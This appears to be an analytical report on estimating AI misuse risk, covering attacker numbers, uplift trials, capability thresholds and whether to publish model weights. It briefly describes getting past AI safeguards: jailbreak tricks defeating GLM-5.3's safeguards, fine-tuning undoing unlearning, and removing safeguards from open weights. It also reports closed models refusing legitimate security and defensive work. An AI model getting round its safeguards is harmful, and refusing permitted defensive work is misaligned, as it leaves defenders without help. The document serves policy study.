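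When errors in several factors are independent, they partly cancel out. Suppose the attempt rate, the added chance of success and the harm per success each have a 90 per cent interval that runs from a tenth of the middle estimate to ten times it. Multiplying the three upper limits gives a harm 1,000 times the middle estimate. But if the errors are independent, and equally likely to be too high or too low by any given factor, the 90 per cent interval for the result extends by a factor of only about 54 in each direction. Knowing the attempt rate exactly would reduce that factor to about 26, so most of the uncertainty would remain.

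Murray and colleagues similarly found that in the nine cyber scenarios, the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage all contributed about equally to the uncertainty. Their nine human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers and the amount of damage than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, while the other quantities have no ceiling. It may also be because attackers reveal so little about themselves.

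To combine such estimates, researchers usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. This produces a distribution of possible harm, and its average can be far above the middle estimate. In the example with three uncertain factors, if each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average is about 19 times the product of the three middle estimates. Most of the expected harm comes from the minority of cases in which several factors are worse than expected.

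Even a simulation can miss the worst cases if the experts never considered them. In the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that their approach probably underestimates harms with rare but enormous losses, and they recommend modelling these separately. According to the cyber study, decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm exceeds a given amount. In the three-factor example, the harm has about a one-in-six chance of being more than ten times the middle estimate.

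## Setting capability thresholds

Capability thresholds should depend on the same factors as expected harm, but developers' published frameworks mostly describe how skilled attackers are. They leave out how many attackers there are and how often they would try.

### The attackers in developers' frameworks

Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in the safety frameworks that twelve AI developers had published by 21 April 2026. The table paraphrases seven of them. Developers revise these documents often, so some wording may have changed since.

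| Developer | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who isn't an expert in the subject | Someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking |
| Anthropic | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree; for novel weapons, moderately resourced teams with expert support | No description |
| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | Well-resourced states |
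| Magic | A malicious non-expert or expert | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power |
| Meta | Small cells of low or moderate skill; well-resourced groups of high skill | Compared with expert teams that would need a month or more |
| Microsoft | People with a science education; experts with doctorates | People of low or medium skill; well-resourced experts |
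| OpenAI | Novices with a basic relevant technical background; experts; terrorists | Lone attackers; professional hackers |

Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe any attackers. Magic gave the most specific description, of a hacker with a level of education, a deadline and a budget. Zhang complains that the other descriptions make it unclear what counts as a "well-resourced" team or how medium skill differs from low. None of the descriptions Zhang quotes includes a number of people or a rate of attempts.

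A framework's wording still implies how many people it covers. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates have enough money for a biological attack, compared with about 20 million science and engineering graduates. A framework that covers graduates therefore includes more than 130 times as many people as one that covers only those biologists. Righetti's attempt rates are lower for graduates, so it includes about 13 times as many attempts.

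Zhang's six attributes would make the descriptions more precise. Each has four or five levels. Money, for example, runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months. Zhang took most of the levels from existing theories, such as models of how people acquire skills, but based the money and time levels mainly on data about past attacks. Nearly all of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, and a quarter of the plots in an American dataset took 20 days or less to plan.

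A full profile can change how a developer tests a model. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher who works alone, knows microbiology and has access to a university laboratory, but has little money or experience with AI. This person doesn't need a model to explain the biology, so a test with novices would measure the wrong kind of help. Zhang suggests recruiting people with doctorates and giving them planning tasks. If developers also stated how many people fit each profile and how often such people attempt an attack, readers could calculate the risk.

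### Righetti's model

Righetti's model does include both numbers. It estimates the yearly risk that one person, or a group of up to five acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, deliberately starts an epidemic. It multiplies six quantities:

1. the number of people with enough money
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who would also succeed outside the laboratory, by getting materials and avoiding the police
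4. the yearly rate at which such people would try
5. the chance that a release causes an epidemic, defined as at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then imagines a future AI that passes two tests. In the first, a randomised trial, it enables an extra 10 per cent of science graduates to make an influenza virus within three months. In the second, it helps graduates write an attack plan that judges appointed by the American national security community score at 7 out of 9. In a 2023 study, teams with only the internet averaged 3.5.

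Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. The ranges in brackets are 90 per cent intervals, and every figure is for the case where the developer adds no safeguards.

| Estimate | Today | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| People able to act (Righetti) | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year (Righetti) | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
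| The same (all 11 reviewers) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| The same (six experts) | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year (Righetti) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| The same (all 11 reviewers) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The same (six experts) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but this is weak confirmation because they had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning. Their answers varied so much that some of their intervals didn't overlap. The experts' medians also aren't very consistent with each other, since the chance of an epidemic triples while expected deaths rise by only 40 per cent. This can happen when each row is the median of separate answers.

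### Checking the central case by hand

The next table multiplies Righetti's central estimates for each group. Where two numbers appear, the first is for today and the second is for the AI scenario.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
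| Would also succeed outside it | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Able to act | 20,100 → 40,200 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 52,000 → 520,000 |
| Attempts per million a year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attacks per year | 0.0060 → 0.0121 | 0.0016 → 0.0343 | 0.0005 → 0.0104 |

The last row sums to 0.0081 attacks a year today and 0.0568 with AI help. Righetti puts the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic at 20 per cent, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16 to 1.1 per cent, which matches the published result. The number of people able to act is about 124,000 today and 1.13 million with AI, somewhat above the published figures, which came from a Monte Carlo simulation and so needn't equal the product of the central values.

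The death estimates don't match as well. Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic gives about 4,100 expected deaths a year today and 28,000 with AI, twice the published numbers. This is probably because 2.5 million is an average, while the published totals seem to be medians of the simulated results. The range for deaths per epidemic is 100,000 to 10 million, with a midpoint of only 1 million on a logarithmic scale. "Expected" deaths should be an average. If the simulated results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their averages would be about four times the medians, or roughly 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with AI.

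One row in Righetti's summary table is mislabelled. It describes the third quantity as the share of people who "would still be caught or stopped", but a more detailed table labels it a success rate, and only that reading reproduces the results. Anyone who repeated the calculation using the summary table's label would assume that 74 per cent of graduates succeed outside the laboratory, instead of 26 per cent. The AI scenario would then have about 3.1 million people able to act and a 2.7 per cent yearly chance of an epidemic.

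### How much depends on intent

The AI scenario makes an epidemic about seven times as likely. If every attempt rate were ten times as high, an epidemic would be ten times as likely even without new AI, at 1.6 per cent a year. If the rates were a tenth of Righetti's estimates, the chance in the AI scenario would be 0.11 per cent a year, below the central estimate for today. Both changes are within Righetti's uncertainty, since the intervals for biologists and graduates extend tenfold in each direction.

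Part of the sevenfold increase comes from a change in intent, because Righetti assumes that the attempt rates of graduates and other people double. Without that doubling, the yearly chance would rise only to 0.69 per cent, about four times today's.

AI also changes which group's intent matters most. Biologists with doctorates account for about 74 per cent of expected attacks today but 21 per cent in the AI scenario, where graduates account for 60 per cent. The apparent slip over assassination plots affects the graduates' rate. Correcting the midpoint of that rate from 0.03 to 0.005 attempts per million halves the chance in the AI scenario, to about 0.56 per cent.

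An error that affects all the attempt rates equally doesn't change the ratio between the two scenarios, so someone who distrusts the absolute numbers can still accept that this kind of AI would multiply the risk several times over. But a developer also needs to know whether the risk was large to begin with, which the ratio doesn't show.

### What uplift trials have found

Uplift is easier to measure than intent, because researchers can give some people an AI model and compare them with people who don't have one. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks, the participants worked in a laboratory without guidance on five tasks that stood in for building a virus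 from a known genetic sequence.

Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but this difference fell just short of significance. Participants with AI also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

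The trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. The researchers had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference in completion runs from 10 percentage points worse with AI to 7 points better. The top of that range is below the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, although Righetti's test uses graduates, a different virus and a longer period.

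Hong and colleagues also estimated that AI made participants 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks, with an upper limit of 2.35. If graduates and other people in Righetti's model gained that much, biologists gained nothing and nobody's intent changed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16 to 0.18 per cent, or to 0.22 per cent at the upper limit. A real attacker would face obstacles that the participants didn't, such as finding a laboratory and supplies, but could keep trying for longer than eight weeks.

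AI helped much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, they also scored higher than experts who had no AI. But just ten people without a science background did most of the written tasks, and another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks. A few participants also found some of the published questions online.

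The two results are compatible because laboratory work takes more than knowing the right answer. Participants in both of Hong and colleagues' groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. The novices on the computer tasks often did worse than the AI models alone, so they weren't getting all the help the models could give. In Righetti's model, the laboratory trial is the better guide to whether someone could make a virus. The computer-based study is more relevant to planning, although answering biology questions isn't the same as organising an attack.

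Both trials used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Participants in the laboratory trial also got GPT-5, but only for the last two weeks. Models have improved a lot since then, and people have had more practice with them, so these results are probably too low for current models.

### What developers conclude about newer models

Anthropic added stronger protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to obtain such weapons. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) thought the decision was largely justified, although they found the evidence from developers' tests weak. Many of the tests were question-and-answer benchmarks on which models already scored close to the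 maximum, and none fully tested manual skill or access to equipment.

Ho and Berg also found thresholds that outsiders couldn't interpret. In one trial for Opus 4, Anthropic counted a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. People with only the internet scored 25 per cent, so a fivefold improvement would mean a score of 125 per cent. Anthropic hadn't published the range of possible scores or explained where the threshold came from.

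Anthropic's later system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, use two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon. Anthropic treats both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

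Anthropic again concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2 but objected that the finding relied too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts.

CB-1 resembles the laboratory half of Righetti's scenario, but "meaningfully help" could mean that an extra 1 per cent of graduates succeed or an extra 20 per cent. In Righetti's model, the larger increase would add 20 times as much risk from graduates as the smaller one. If a developer reports only that a model has crossed CB-1, outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

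### From a tolerated risk to a threshold

A developer or regulator could choose the threshold by first deciding how much added risk to tolerate. Considering only graduates, and keeping Righetti's central estimates for the other factors:

added yearly chance of an epidemic = 20 million × added laboratory success × 0.26 × attempt rate × 0.20

With an attempt rate of 0.03 per million, the right-hand side comes to 0.031 times the added laboratory success. If society will tolerate at most an extra chance of one in 1,000 a year, the limit on added success is 0.001 ÷ 0.031, or about 3.2 percentage points. A model that raises graduates' success rate by more than that needs safeguards. The next table repeats the calculation for other tolerances and for both ends of Righetti's interval for the attempt rate.

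| Tolerated added chance per year | 0.003 attempts per million | 0.03 attempts per million | 0.3 attempts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.2 points | 0.32 points | 0.03 points |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32 points | 3.2 points | 0.32 points |
| 1 in 100 | No limit | 32 points | 3.2 points |

Some of these limits are too small to test. A trial would need about 380 people in each group, five times as many as Hong and colleagues had, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in success from 1 to 4.2 per cent. Detecting a rise of 0.32 points would take about 17,500 in each group. Their trial couldn't exclude a benefit of up to 7 points, so it can't show that even the models of mid-2025 were below a limit of 3.2 points.

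How much risk to tolerate is a value judgment, and developers have mostly avoided making it. Zhang cites several reviews that found no explicit numerical risk tolerances in the industry. OpenAI's framework counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Righetti argues that the AI scenario meets this definition because it adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, worth about $100 billion at $8.75 million per life. But that figure is an average, and in about 99 years out of 100 in the scenario, nobody would die in such an epidemic. The definition covers the size of a harm but not its acceptable probability, so a rule based on size alone would count even a one-in-a-billion chance of a severe harm.

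Righetti compares the risk with other threats to public health and concludes that it "demands action, but not overreaction". Tens of thousands of expected deaths a year would justify specific safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous biological requests, but not giving up AI's benefits to medicine. Righetti likens this to governments making cars safer by requiring seat belts instead of banning driving. The estimate covers only small groups trying to start an epidemic, so a full risk limit would also have to account for states, larger groups and other weapons.

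### The case against numerical thresholds

Critics object that nobody can estimate intent well enough to use it in such calculations. Experts have argued for years over whether to quantify the risk of terrorism at all. Matthew Bunn and John Mueller, for example, used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached very different conclusions. Forecasts of very rare attacks are also hard to check against past attacks, and a wave of copycat attacks could quickly make a threshold based on last year's rate outdated.

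A result can also look precise even when the analyst had a lot of freedom in choosing the attempt rate. In the one-in-1,000 row, a developer that wanted to release a model could choose the lowest rate and allow a 32-point increase in success, while a cautious regulator citing the same source could choose the highest and allow only 0.32 points.

Defenders of numerical thresholds reply that a verbal threshold requires the same guesses. A company that adds safeguards only once a model can "meaningfully help" novices has already assumed something about how many novices would misuse it. Writing the assumption down lets other people dispute it. Righetti recommends keeping the risk model simple, including experts who disagree, explaining the reasoning behind each estimate, and updating the figures as evidence arrives.

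The reply makes a convincing case for publishing the calculation, but not for treating its central result as the limit, because a hundredfold range in the attempt rate is too wide to justify 3.2 points over 2 or 10. The calculation can still settle extreme cases. At a tolerance of one in 1,000, a model that raised graduates' success by 40 points would exceed the limit at all three attempt rates, and one that raised it by 0.1 points would stay within it at all three. Between those extremes, the decision depends on how cautious to be about intent. If a developer states the risk it tolerates and the attempt rate it assumed, others can at least check that choice.

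## Deciding whether to release model weights openly

A company that hosts an AI model can add safeguards when the model crosses a capability threshold, and tighten them if they fail. If it publishes the weights, anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards, and the company can't take the copies back. Publishing the weights therefore changes every term in the calculation of expected misuse.

| Term | Hosted model | Published weights |
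|---|---|---|
| People with access | The company can ban users or withdraw the model | Anyone who has a copy and can run it, including people who get one years later |
| Attempt rate | Some people hold back because the company may be watching | The company can't see what people do with private copies |
| Added chance of success | Safeguards block some dangerous help | Users can remove the safeguards and train the model further for an attack |
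| Harm per success | The company may notice an attack early and warn the victims | It won't notice, but the victims can use the same model to defend themselves |

Removing safeguards takes little work. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, report that leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge failed after researchers trained the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, because nobody can reactivate what a model never learned, but a user can still paste the missing information into a prompt. Licences are also hard to enforce. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, mention allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited.

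A hosted model's safeguards can offset its larger number of users, as an invented example shows. If 100 million people use a hosted model for a year, and one in 100,000 users tries to commit a crime with it each year, there are 1,000 attempts. The safeguards deny useful help in 95 per cent of them, which leaves 50. If a million people use a published model for five years, the same rate also gives 50 attempts, with no safeguards in the way. But the rate could be well above that among downloaders, because people whom a hosted service has refused have more reason to download a model. If a tenth of the 950 blocked attempts moved to the published model, its total would rise from 50 to 145.

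Copies of a model may last for decades, but releasing it adds danger only until another model that is equally capable and equally unguarded is free to download. If that would have happened after six months anyway, the first release adds about six months of exposure. The weakness of this reasoning is that each developer in turn can say somebody else was about to publish. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over many releases, even if each looks acceptable alone.

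### How many people can use a published model

Far more people can download a large model than can run it. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, many times what an ordinary laptop has (Cornelißen, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). Adapting a model also takes skill. Tse and colleagues conclude that well-resourced attackers pose most of the misuse risk from the largest models.

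However, once one professional group removes a model's safeguards and publishes the result, people with no relevant skill can use it. They don't need their own hardware either, because other companies host open models and sell access to them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the British government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, estimates that a long simulated cyberattack cost about $46 to run with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' own prices.

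Suppose a million people want to use a published model, but only 1,000 of them can remove its safeguards. At one attempt per 100,000 people a year, those 1,000 would make one attempt in a century, while the whole million would make ten a year. The first figure is right only if none of the 1,000 shares a modified copy. That seems unlikely, because people can remove safeguards out of curiosity or annoyance at being refused, without wanting to hurt anyone. For most harms, the number of people who can rent access to a modified copy is therefore a better estimate of exposure than the number who could make one.

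### The case for restriction

People who favour restriction argue that a tiny share of malicious users is enough to do harm when the number of users is large, and that nobody can reverse a mistaken release. If a million people can use an unguarded model and one in 100,000 is malicious, there are ten attackers, and the developer can neither identify them nor cut them off.

Anthropic, which has a commercial interest because it sells access to closed models, made this case against GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple tricks got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests, but never worked against safeguarded Claude models. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software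 flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview.

The bypass rates are a less serious part of Anthropic's complaint than the model's capability, because better safeguards wouldn't have lasted. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust they are. The main effect of weak safeguards is that unskilled attackers don't have to find a modified copy.

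Each month that a developer holds back the weights also gives defenders another month to fix vulnerabilities. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software before attackers had a similar model. AISI found that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

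Because a developer can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw a published one, waiting can be the better choice even when publishing looks worthwhile. Suppose publishing has a 90 per cent chance of a $2 billion net benefit and a 10 per cent chance of an $8 billion net loss. Publishing now is worth $1 billion on average. If the developer could learn which case is true by hosting the model for six months, and the delay would reduce the benefit by a quarter, waiting is worth $1.35 billion on average (90 per cent of $1.5 billion). The advantage disappears if the developer learns nothing from those six months, or if a rival publishes an equally dangerous model in the meantime.

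Supporters of openness answer that the predicted attacks haven't happened. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, made this point on 6 October, over a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. No one had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for a ban. But six weeks is a short time, and an attacker who runs a private copy leaves no record with the developer. Özcan and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the absence of catastrophic misuse was not evidence of safety.

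Later that month, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that seemed to show AI's cyber risks beginning to materialise. Even that evidence is ambiguous, because somebody has to find and report a flaw before it can be disclosed, so the surge may partly show defenders at work. Lambert similarly wrote that the strain on overstretched emergency teams "seems like the system working".

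### The case for openness

Supporters of open release say that far more people would use a model for defence and research than for attacks. Defenders can run an open model on their own machines, adapt it to their systems and keep sensitive data away from outside companies. Safety researchers need the weights for some of their experiments, and AISI's transparency team uses open models.

Closed models can also fail to help defenders during an attack. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an accidental cyberattack by OpenAI on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 after closed models didn't help it defend itself. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol also refused security requests from the letter's author. Another letter from the company, *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, argues that openness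 "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer".

Refusals that stop attackers also frustrate defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Advocates of restriction would solve this by giving vetted defenders a less restricted closed model. This helps large organisations more than a small team that hasn't applied for access before it discovers a break-in.

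The other main argument for open models is that they help prevent a mass concentration of power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute called this the clearest reason for them, as quoted in Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Restriction reduces the number of people with access, but it doesn't guarantee that those who still have it are benign. Sanz-García and colleagues found more psychopathy among managers and people in certain other occupations than among adults generally, though the samples were too mixed to support much of a conclusion about the heads of AI companies or governments.

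The danger from institutions needs a separate calculation, because there are few of them and each could do enormous damage. If five organisations controlled the strongest models, and each had a 1 per cent chance per year of falling under malicious control, the chance of at least one doing so within ten years would be about 40 per cent. The 1 per cent is invented, because nobody has a good estimate of the real figure. People who favour restriction can reply that a malicious director, unlike a malicious downloader, needs the cooperation of staff and has to get past boards, courts and regulators. Open weights also do less to spread power if only rich organisations can afford to run them.

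There are commercial interests on both sides of the debate. Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, runs the chipmaker Nvidia. Lawfare cites an Axios report that every three to five months, leading AI companies or their allies lobby the Trump administration to ban open weights. These interests are a reason to prefer test results from bodies like AISI and CAISI, though they don't make either side's argument wrong.

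### Which models to compare with

If similar help is already available, publishing another model may add little risk. Both sides accept this principle but can disagree about what counts as available. The figures below are Z.ai's results, as reported by Cornelißen and by Baptista and Chen.

| Test | GLM-5.2 (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Mythos 5 (vetted organisations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
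| Developing attacks (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

The right baseline for judging a release is the best model that a malicious person could already use without effective safeguards. By that standard GLM-5.3 added capability, because it completes more than three times as many attack tasks as GLM-5.2. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It adds almost nothing compared with Mythos 5, but that comparison is less relevant to misuse because an ordinary criminal can't get Mythos 5. How much harm GLM-5.3 adds still depends on how many people use it to attack and how well their targets are defended.

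### Why a count of good and bad users isn't enough

Releasing a model's weights openly can reduce total harm, even if it also helps attackers, when defenders use the model to fix flaws first. Suppose criminals exploit 100 software flaws a year, at a cost of $2 million each. An open model would let them exploit 300, but defenders use the same model to repair 80 per cent of those flaws before criminals can exploit them. Criminals then exploit the remaining 60, and the yearly loss falls from $200 million to $120 million.

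The loss goes up if defenders repair fewer than two thirds of the flaws in time, no matter how many defenders there are. Ten thousand volunteers don't prevent much harm if they all report the same flaw to a company that takes a year to fix it.

Zhang points out that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while a defender has to guard against all of them. If a system has 100 flaws and defenders have a 99 per cent chance of fixing each one, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one remains. But finding a flaw is usually only the start of an attack. AISI's simulated attack on a company network has 32 steps, and on average GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11. If a real network had a 10 per cent chance of detecting the intruder at each step, about 3 per cent of attackers would complete all 32 unnoticed. AISI's simulations have no active defenders, so they don't show whether the attacker's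 advantage of needing only one flaw outweighs the defender's many chances to detect the attack.

The harm from one successful engineered epidemic can outweigh the benefits of open weights to a very large number of good users. Suppose a million researchers each gain $1,000 a year from an open model, or $1 billion in total, and one person a year uses it to attempt an attack. If the model raises that person's chance of success by one percentage point, a successful attack kills 100,000 people, and each life is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $10 billion a year, ten times the benefit. Defenders could use the model to design vaccines, but they can't immunize people as easily as they update software.

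### How developers and governments have treated malicious users

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, OpenAI trained them for biological and cyber misuse to find out how dangerous a determined attacker could make them. It then compared the results with those of other open and closed models. Zhang reports that on a test of practical biological knowledge, the larger gpt-oss model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed model o3. Leading open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

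OpenAI's approach considers what a worst-case attacker could do, rather than how many attackers there are. If a skilled and well-funded attacker gains nothing over existing open models, the number of attackers hardly matters. According to Zhang, however, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss could add some new biological capability. Even a small gain can matter across many users, so the comparison supported releasing the model, but how often people attempt misuse was still relevant.

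The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Z.ai and the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI published together in November 2026, also calls for worst-case testing. Since the developer can't screen users after publication, it recommends a lower capability threshold for open models than for closed ones. It sorts releases into three zones:

| Zone | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even for maliciously modified versions | Publish the weights |
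| Yellow | Tolerable with further measures | Release in stages, or limit access while evaluating |
| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone publication |

The framework describes four kinds of user, from ordinary people with ready-made tools to attackers with the resources of an AI developer. It doesn't estimate how many of them are malicious or how often they would try to cause harm. It leaves the final decision to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could follow it carefully and put the same model in different zones. It also calls for lighter checks on models much less capable than the best closed ones, although such a model could still be far more capable than anything else attackers can use freely.

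Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as a good example of staged release, in a framework that the model's developer, Z.ai, helped write. Z.ai announced the model on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights because, Cornelißen reports, the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first. Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. The two-week delay was better than none, but it gave the world very little time to repair its software.

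China's government could stop such releases but has so far allowed them. Webster writes that in July Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", and argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a ban, because the authorities already watch the Chinese internet closely, and thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests is a more plausible trigger. Analysts cited in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) warned that a policy change could be close.

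Western governments have mostly tested open models and set conditions for developers. CAISI and AISI publish assessments of Chinese models, and AISI advises organisations to strengthen their defences before more dangerous models become freely available. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers of the riskiest models, including open ones, should evaluate them, test them against attacks and report serious incidents. Zhang notes that British and American bodies have recognised withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to withhold them.

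### Working out the break-even rate

For a decision to publish, the break-even rate also has to allow for how long people have access and how many attacks defences stop:

break-even rate = net benefit of publishing ÷ (added person-years × added chance of success × harm per success × share of attacks that defences don't stop)

A developer could use it as follows:

1. Choose one class of harm, such as extortion or a deliberate epidemic, and estimate the damage from a success.
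2. Train a worst-case version of the model and measure how much it raises an attacker's chance of success above that with the best unguarded alternative.
3. Estimate how many people could use a modified copy, and how long it will be before an equivalent model is freely available. Multiplying the two gives the added person-years.
4. Set a plausible range for the attempt rate. Include people whom hosted services have turned away, and count every automated attempt.
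5. Estimate what share of attacks defenders would stop, given how quickly they can act.
6. Estimate how much more benefit publishing would bring than hosting the model, and calculate the break-even rate.

In this invented example, two million people could use the model, and an equivalent would appear in six months.

| | Extortion | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit of publishing | $2 billion | $2 billion |
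| Added person-years | 1 million | 1 million |
| Added chance of success | 5 points | 1 point |
| Harm per success | $2 million | $1 trillion |
| Attacks that defences don't stop | 50% | 100% |
| Break-even attempts per million person-years | 40,000 | 0.2 |

Software could make a rate as high as 40,000 extortion attempts per million people a year realistic. One extortionist in every 10,000 people would be enough if each ran 400 automated attempts a year.

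Whether the expected loss from an epidemic outweighs the benefit of publishing depends on which of Righetti's rates applies. At the central rate for science graduates, 0.03 attempts per million, the expected loss is $300 million, well below the benefit. At the top of the interval, 0.3, it is $3 billion, and publishing isn't worthwhile. The developer also has to add up the losses from all classes of harm before comparing them with the benefit, because the total can exceed the benefit even if no single loss does.

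The developer can publish the weights if the break-even rate is above the whole plausible range, and should keep them private if it is below the whole range. When the rate falls inside the range, as it does for the epidemic, it is usually better to host the model first, because the developer can still publish the weights later if the evidence is reassuring.

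## Screening users and granting tiered access

A company that hosts a model can give some people a less restricted version than others. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Anyone with a paid plan can use Claude Fable 5.2, but a weaker model answers many questions about hacking and biology instead (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2*). Claude Mythos 5.2 costs the same, but Anthropic limits it to security specialists and life scientists it has vetted (Anthropic, *Claude Mythos 5.2*).

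The line between the two groups can move quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic at first thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release of such a model, but released one publicly less than three months later.

### Who qualifies and what the companies check

Security specialists apply through a scheme with three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out.

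| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
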